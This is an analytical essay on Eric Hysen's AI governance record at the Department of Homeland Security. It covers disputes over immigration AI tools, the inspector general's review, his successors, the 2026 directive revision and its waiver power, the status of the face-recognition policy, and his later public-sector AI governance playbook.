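Immigrant-rights groups objected to the tools themselves. In June 2024, Just Futures Law and Mijente argued in *Automating Deportation* (2024) that AI had become pervasive in DHS decisions about immigrants. That September, Just Futures Law and more than 140 other groups sent Mayorkas a letter, *Cancel DHS Use of AI Technologies for Immigration Enforcement and Adjudication* (2024), and copied Hysen.

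The groups could cite a March 2024 directive from the White House budget office that required agencies to apply minimum safeguards to any AI that affected people's rights or safety. These included real-world testing, human oversight and monitoring for discrimination. An agency that could not meet them by December 1 had to stop using the AI or obtain an extension or waiver. In their letter, the groups asked DHS to cancel or suspend every immigration tool that did not comply. They named a USCIS program that flagged asylum applications as possible fraud, two ICE programs that rated the risk posed by individual immigrants, and CBP's surveillance towers.

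In their letter, the groups argued that the towers contradicted the department's promise not to use AI for the "surveillance, or tracking of individuals". But Policy Statement 139-06 prohibits only "improper" surveillance or tracking, a qualifier the groups left out, so the towers did not plainly break the rule.

In his December post, Hysen answered many of the objections. He had identified 39 AI uses that affected rights or safety, 29 of them already deployed. Of the deployed uses, 24 met the safeguards. Hysen issued no waivers, but the budget office had given the other five up to another year to comply. Those five included two tools that CBP used to search social media and an app that translated informal conversations with travellers.

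One of the disputed ICE programs, Hurricane Score, estimates how likely a person is to break the terms of release from detention. ICE staff see the score when making decisions about that person's case. Hysen acknowledged that ICE had not tested it enough for bias. His team and ICE then compared scores with who had absconded, and found no meaningful differences in accuracy by age, gender or country of origin. The review led to a test that ICE should already have done, but Hysen published none of the figures. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* called this kind of check an important part of a chief AI officer's job, but noted that it did not address other risks, such as high scores for people who would not abscond.

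The other ICE program, the Risk Classification Assessment, recommends whether to detain people after an arrest. Hysen left it off the inventory because it follows rules that people wrote and does not learn from data. That was a fair reading of the budget office's definition, which excluded such systems. But the groups worried mainly about how the program affected people, and they pointed to lawsuits alleging that ICE had secretly changed it to increase detention. A rule-based program can have that effect as easily as one that learns. The AI safeguards did not apply to the program, but Hysen said it remained subject to the department's ordinary IT, privacy and civil rights oversight.

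The most far-reaching disagreement was over which AI needed the safeguards. The budget office presumed that many law enforcement and immigration uses affected rights or safety, but let chief AI officers decide otherwise if the output was not "a principal basis" for a decision. Hysen exempted 27 uses this way. He exempted CBP's towers because their AI only distinguished people from objects of a similar shape, and agents reviewed every alert. He said he would have decided differently if the AI had predicted who was a smuggler or sent out agents automatically. He still ordered CBP to apply the safeguards to the towers by February 2025.

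Just Security replied that the towers' whole purpose was to find people for agents to detain. It also objected to exemptions for ICE tools that translated and extracted information from phones and email, since that information could be used in a prosecution. Hysen's distinction is reasonable for the towers, whose AI makes no judgement about a particular person. It is harder to defend for the phone and email tools, because a mistranslation could count against someone even if an officer reviewed it.

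*Just Security* also said the inventory greatly increased openness, but found that CBP had given the same paragraph for every rights- or safety-related use without an extension. The paragraph said only that CBP had dealt with the risks and that the details might be sensitive. Hysen had described this cultural problem in March.

Three days after his post, 13 House members asked DHS to suspend AI that did not meet the federal rules, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Grijalva (2024). The post had already covered some of their questions, such as whether DHS would publish a full inventory. The members also went further, asking how often officers rejected an AI recommendation and how people would learn that AI had played a part in their case. The rejection rate matters most for Hysen's defence, which relied heavily on human review, because review offers little protection if officers nearly always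 agree with the software.

By the end of 2024, DHS had shut down two of the disputed tools, the asylum fraud program and one that predicted approvals of a USCIS form, according to Just Futures Law's analysis in *Five Findings from an Analysis* (Tech Policy Press). The deadline and the campaign may both have contributed.

### The inspector general's review

In a broader review published at the end of January 2025, the month Hysen left, the DHS inspector general praised the department for appointing a chief AI officer and issuing AI policies, but made 20 recommendations. DHS had written an AI strategy in December 2020, before Hysen became CIO, but had never produced a plan to carry it out. According to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds*, it was unclear when AI that might affect privacy or rights needed a formal privacy compliance review. Seldon, in *OIG*,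 reported that a lack of resources had held back oversight.

The inspector general also found that DHS had no formal process for checking the data in its AI reporting. This seems to conflict with GAO's decision to close its recommendation on the inventory after DHS issued new guidance in October 2024. The inspector general may have examined an earlier period or wanted evidence that the components were following the guidance. DHS agreed with all 20 of the inspector general's recommendations, but most of the work of carrying them out was left to Hysen's successors.

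## Departure in January 2025 and what followed

Hysen left DHS in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration. The president appoints the department's CIO, and such appointees normally leave with the president who chose them, because a new administration can dismiss them and wants its own people in charge of policy.

### His successors

Antoine McCord, a former Marine who had worked in intelligence and for the defence technology company Anduril, became CIO in March 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS taps Antoine McCord for top tech post* (2025) reported that he arrived alongside affiliates of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, and that he was excited about AI. He became chief AI officer the same month and held both jobs until August 2026, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*.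 *DHS CIO Antoine McCord to exit agency* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that he also ran the department's biometrics office and was acting chief information security officer. Hysen had held only two of these four jobs and spent about half his time on AI, so McCord probably had less time for it.

Another official, David Larrimore, had a stint as chief AI officer. Wilkinson (2026) gives no dates for it in *The revolving door for tech officials at Trump's DHS*, but Hysen held the post until January 2025 and McCord held it from March, so Larrimore most likely served between them.

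McCord took more direct control of the components' technology than Hysen, who had worked mainly through the annual budget request. He moved headquarters staff into CIO posts at the components. Jamison (2026), in *Kyle Schutt to Serve as Acting DHS Chief Information Officer*, also credits McCord with consolidating IT contracts and giving the department's CIO a stronger role in choosing the components' CIOs. More central control could help with a problem that auditors had found at the border, where each component paid for and built its own systems. But people at DHS described "tumult" and internal friction to Wilkinson. McCord also restructured the CIO's office. DHS did not answer repeated questions about the details, so it is unclear how this affected teams from Hysen's time, such as the AI Corps and the customer experience directorate.

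Kyle Schutt, a software engineer and former DOGE member, replaced McCord as acting CIO on August 31, 2026. He had been chief technology officer of the online fundraising platform Revv and had helped develop WinRed, the Republican Party's fundraising platform. He also took over the biometrics office. In an October 19 update, GovCIO Media & Research said it was unclear whether he was also chief AI officer. By then, a new version of the department's AI directive had given that post much more power.

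### The revised AI directive

Randolph Alles, the under secretary for management, signed the original January 2025 version of Directive 139-08. The revision took effect in September 2026, and DHS released it in October without an announcement. Most of the content stayed the same, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026).

The ban on improper large-scale surveillance remains, with small changes. FedScoop's list of the 2025 prohibitions included the word "indiscriminate", which does not appear in the passage Wilkinson quotes from the new text. That passage also groups predictions of a person's emotional state or future behaviour with surveillance, whereas in 2025 they were listed among the factors that could not be improperly considered in AI-supported decisions. Neither change obviously weakens the ban.

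DHS removed or edited passages about promoting equity, underserved communities and environmental sustainability, as other agencies had done under Trump. It also changed the duty of the chief privacy officer, who previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections and now must ensure that it "complies" with them. The new wording makes it harder for the officer to object to a system that breaks no rule but still leaves people with less privacy.

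The most disputed change lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the bans on particular uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the officer can grant a waiver without having the department's privacy or civil rights staff review it, without telling lawmakers or the public, and without setting an end date. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," he told Wilkinson. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, acknowledged that a waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, but still called it "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through" because a capable official could write a justification for almost anything.

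An ICE spokesperson told Wilkinson that the agency's AI was subject to governance, documentation and reporting requirements, and that ICE would check one disputed contract against the directive. The spokesperson called the technology "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires agencies to use for AI. The statement did not address the waiver.

In September 2026, ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a disputed $125 million contract for services that would let the agency monitor a million people and identify possible crime and fraud before they happen. DHS had been working on the system with another contractor, CACI, since at least 2020, before Hysen's return and Trump's second term. ICE may not need a waiver for the project. The directive bans only "improper" surveillance and prediction, a qualifier that dates from Hysen's time, and the department can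 argue that its program is proper.

The waiver still goes further than the powers Hysen had. He could waive the White House's safeguards for particular uses or exempt uses from them, but critics could dispute his exemptions because he had explained some of them in public. The new power applies to the prohibitions themselves and, according to Bowman, requires no notice to anyone outside the department. Wilkinson does not report that anyone has used it, and the public may not find out if someone does.

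The revision also directs DHS to share its custom code, AI models and related data across the government and to publish AI code as open-source software. This follows *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a government-wide memo from Vought, the White House budget director. Bowman said publication could make DHS more transparent, but worried that one component would adopt a model that another had reviewed for a different purpose. Hysen's exemption for CBP's surveillance towers, for example, depended on the narrow job their AI did, so it would give little basis for judging the same software in a different job.

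### Is the face-recognition directive still in force?

The status of Directive 026-11, the September 2023 face-recognition policy, is unsettled. It was still on the department's website on February 14, 2025, but disappeared shortly afterwards, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*.

That May, staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency, published the report *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by TSA* (2025). They wrote that DHS had not clarified whether the directive still applied, and recommended that DHS either restore it and confirm that it was binding or issue something equivalent. DHS officials told the press that the directive's removal was routine website maintenance and did not "represent a change in policy", according to Biometric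 Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*. But Illinois and Chicago allege in a lawsuit against the department that DHS rescinded the directive on or before February 14, 2025, as Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* reported in January 2026.

The department's statement implies that the directive is in force. But the statement is less convincing because DHS did not tell the board's staff the same thing or put the document back online, though it could easily have done either. The lawsuit's claim is still an allegation.

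The answer matters because ICE agents use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to scan faces and fingerprints in the street. The lawsuit alleges that DHS launched the app around June 2025 and has used it more than 100,000 times. An internal DHS document says that the app may collect information about people regardless of citizenship, and that the department keeps new biometric data for 15 years. People cannot decline a scan, and the 2023 directive would not have let them, since its opt-out for US citizens did not cover law enforcement.

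Two of the directive's other rules would apply, however. New uses of face recognition needed approval from the department's CIO, who was McCord by then. And a match could not be the sole basis for enforcement, so a trained person had to check it first. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, says ICE officials described a match in the app as a "definitive determination" of someone's status that takes precedence even over a birth certificate. If agents act on that view, they break both the 2023 rule and a similar one in the January 2025 version of Directive 139-08. Directive 139-08 therefore gave people some protection on paper even if DHS had dropped the face-recognition policy.

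Some of the directive's safeguards had not worked well before it disappeared. The board's staff found that the chief privacy officer had not carried out the required review of TSA's use of face recognition, according to EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA’s Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025). The directive had been in place for about 16 months when Hysen left. ICE's use of Clearview AI, a company that built its face database from social media photographs, also began before the change of administration. ICE placed an order worth up to about $1.1 million in September 2024, and a year later awarded Clearview a contract reportedly worth $9.2 million.

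### Salesforce and Berkeley

In August 2025, Hysen joined Salesforce, a business software company, as chief AI and transformation officer for legal and corporate affairs (DeRosa, 2025, *Ex-DHS AI Chief Joins Salesforce's Legal Team As Tech Exec*). He works with Sabastian Niles, the company's president and chief legal officer, on using AI in its legal, compliance, government and public affairs teams. The job is mostly internal, but Hysen said in a LinkedIn post announcing it that he would also work with public- and private-sector customers, according to GovCon Wire.

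He also became an executive fellow in applied technology policy at the University of California, Berkeley. CITRIS Policy Lab's *UC Berkeley Tech Policy* describes the fellowship as an eight-month program run by the university's School of Information and its Goldman School of Public Policy. There he wrote *Best Practices in Public-Sector AI Governance*, a playbook for officials who must set rules for their organisation's use of AI. Berkeley published it in 2026, by April at the latest.

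### The playbook

Hysen compared 66 AI governance policies from US public bodies, interviewed 10 federal, state, local and international leaders, and drew on his own experience at DHS. He found that 43 states had set up some form of AI governance, according to MeriTalk. Many programs had few staff, and states differed in how they defined AI, who oversaw it and how much they made public.

The playbook covers three kinds of risk, taken from guidance by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how an organisation designs or deploys AI. It divides governance into five stages, and much of its advice clearly relates to what had gone wrong at DHS.

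For the first stage, writing the policy, Hysen advises governments to start with a vision of what AI could do for them, adopt "minimum viable governance" that covers only the core concepts, use standard definitions, and update the policy regularly but not too often. The department had had trouble with definitions in its own AI inventory.

The second stage is leadership and resources. One person should clearly be in charge, whatever their title, with visible support from senior leaders. Governance boards should keep departments aligned without micromanaging them, and AI staff in different offices should have ways to share what they learn. By this standard, DHS had slipped by October 2026, when an outside publication could not identify its chief AI officer.

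In the third stage, intake and inventory, officials find out what AI the organisation has. Hysen wants them to distinguish AI systems from their uses, since one system can have several uses with different risks. He also wants them to collect information early and more than once, ask for more when the risk is higher, and build automatic checks into purchasing, budgeting and security reviews. The playbook keeps Hysen's old idea of governing AI through ordinary IT management, but adds the questions about AI that GAO had found missing from the department's IT reviews.

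The fourth stage, risk assessment and management, sorts uses into practical tiers, requires structured impact assessments and calls for continued monitoring after deployment. Hysen warns of the "subtle, cumulative ways in which AI systems can shape human decision-making", in a passage quoted in StateScoop's *States move to formalize AI governance as adoption expands, report finds*. This puts his view closer to that of the members of Congress who asked in 2024 how often officers rejected an AI recommendation.

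The last stage is publication and engagement, which means telling the public how the government uses AI and continuing to consult the people it affects.

Hysen concludes that no single structure suits every government, but that those making the fastest progress have a clear mission, an accountable leader with resources, light but reliable processes, risk assessments that direct effort where it is needed, and regular publication. His method is good for describing what governments have written down and what their leaders think works, but it provides weaker evidence that these habits prevent harm. A policy document does not show whether staff follow it, and the 10 people he interviewed may well have been judging programs they ran themselves.

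### Minimum viable governance and the waiver

The phrase resembles "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the smallest version of a product worth releasing, which a team then improves as people use it. Hysen had spent much of his career replacing huge upfront plans with small releases, and the playbook applies a similar idea to rules. An office with two or three people can put a short policy into practice, while a long one may go unused or delay useful projects. DHS roughly did this itself, issuing a short policy statement first and a fuller directive 17 months later. StateScoop cites a simple rule from Pennsylvania's early generative AI pilot, which barred employees from entering sensitive or personal information.

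The playbook came out months before DHS revised its directive, so Hysen was not responding to the waiver, but the dispute is still a good test of his advice. A short policy has fewer rules, so each one matters more. Even well-chosen rules guarantee very little if one official can suspend any of them in private. Hysen's advice to put one person clearly in charge increases this risk, because the same person may both run the AI program and decide when its rules apply.

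Other parts of the playbook offer some protection, because a government that published its decisions and consulted the public, as Hysen recommends, would disclose its waivers and have to defend them. But publication is the last of his five stages, and an agency in a hurry could adopt the light process and delay disclosure. A sound minimum policy would therefore have to specify from the start who can grant an exception, who reviews it, when it expires and when the public hears of it. A longer rulebook without such limits would have the same weakness, so the dispute is more an argument against open-ended waivers than against short policies.

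Even strict rules for exceptions would not have bound the next administration. Congress required DHS to have an AI policy, but the department wrote the policy and could rewrite it. Hysen's advice to keep policies up to date assumes that updates will improve them, but updates also include changes like the 2026 revision.

Hysen wrote the playbook while working for Salesforce, which sells AI to governments and stands to gain if public agencies buy it faster and with less paperwork. The Living Library's *Best Practices in Public-Sector AI Governance* notes that the playbook discusses the federal shift towards quicker adoption and a lighter regulatory burden. His employer's interest is a good reason to ask for evidence when he recommends lighter processes, but it does not explain where his views came from. In 2023, two years before he joined the company, he was already arguing that DHS should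 govern AI as part of its ordinary IT management. Some of his advice would also make sales harder, especially the checks during purchasing and the monitoring after deployment.
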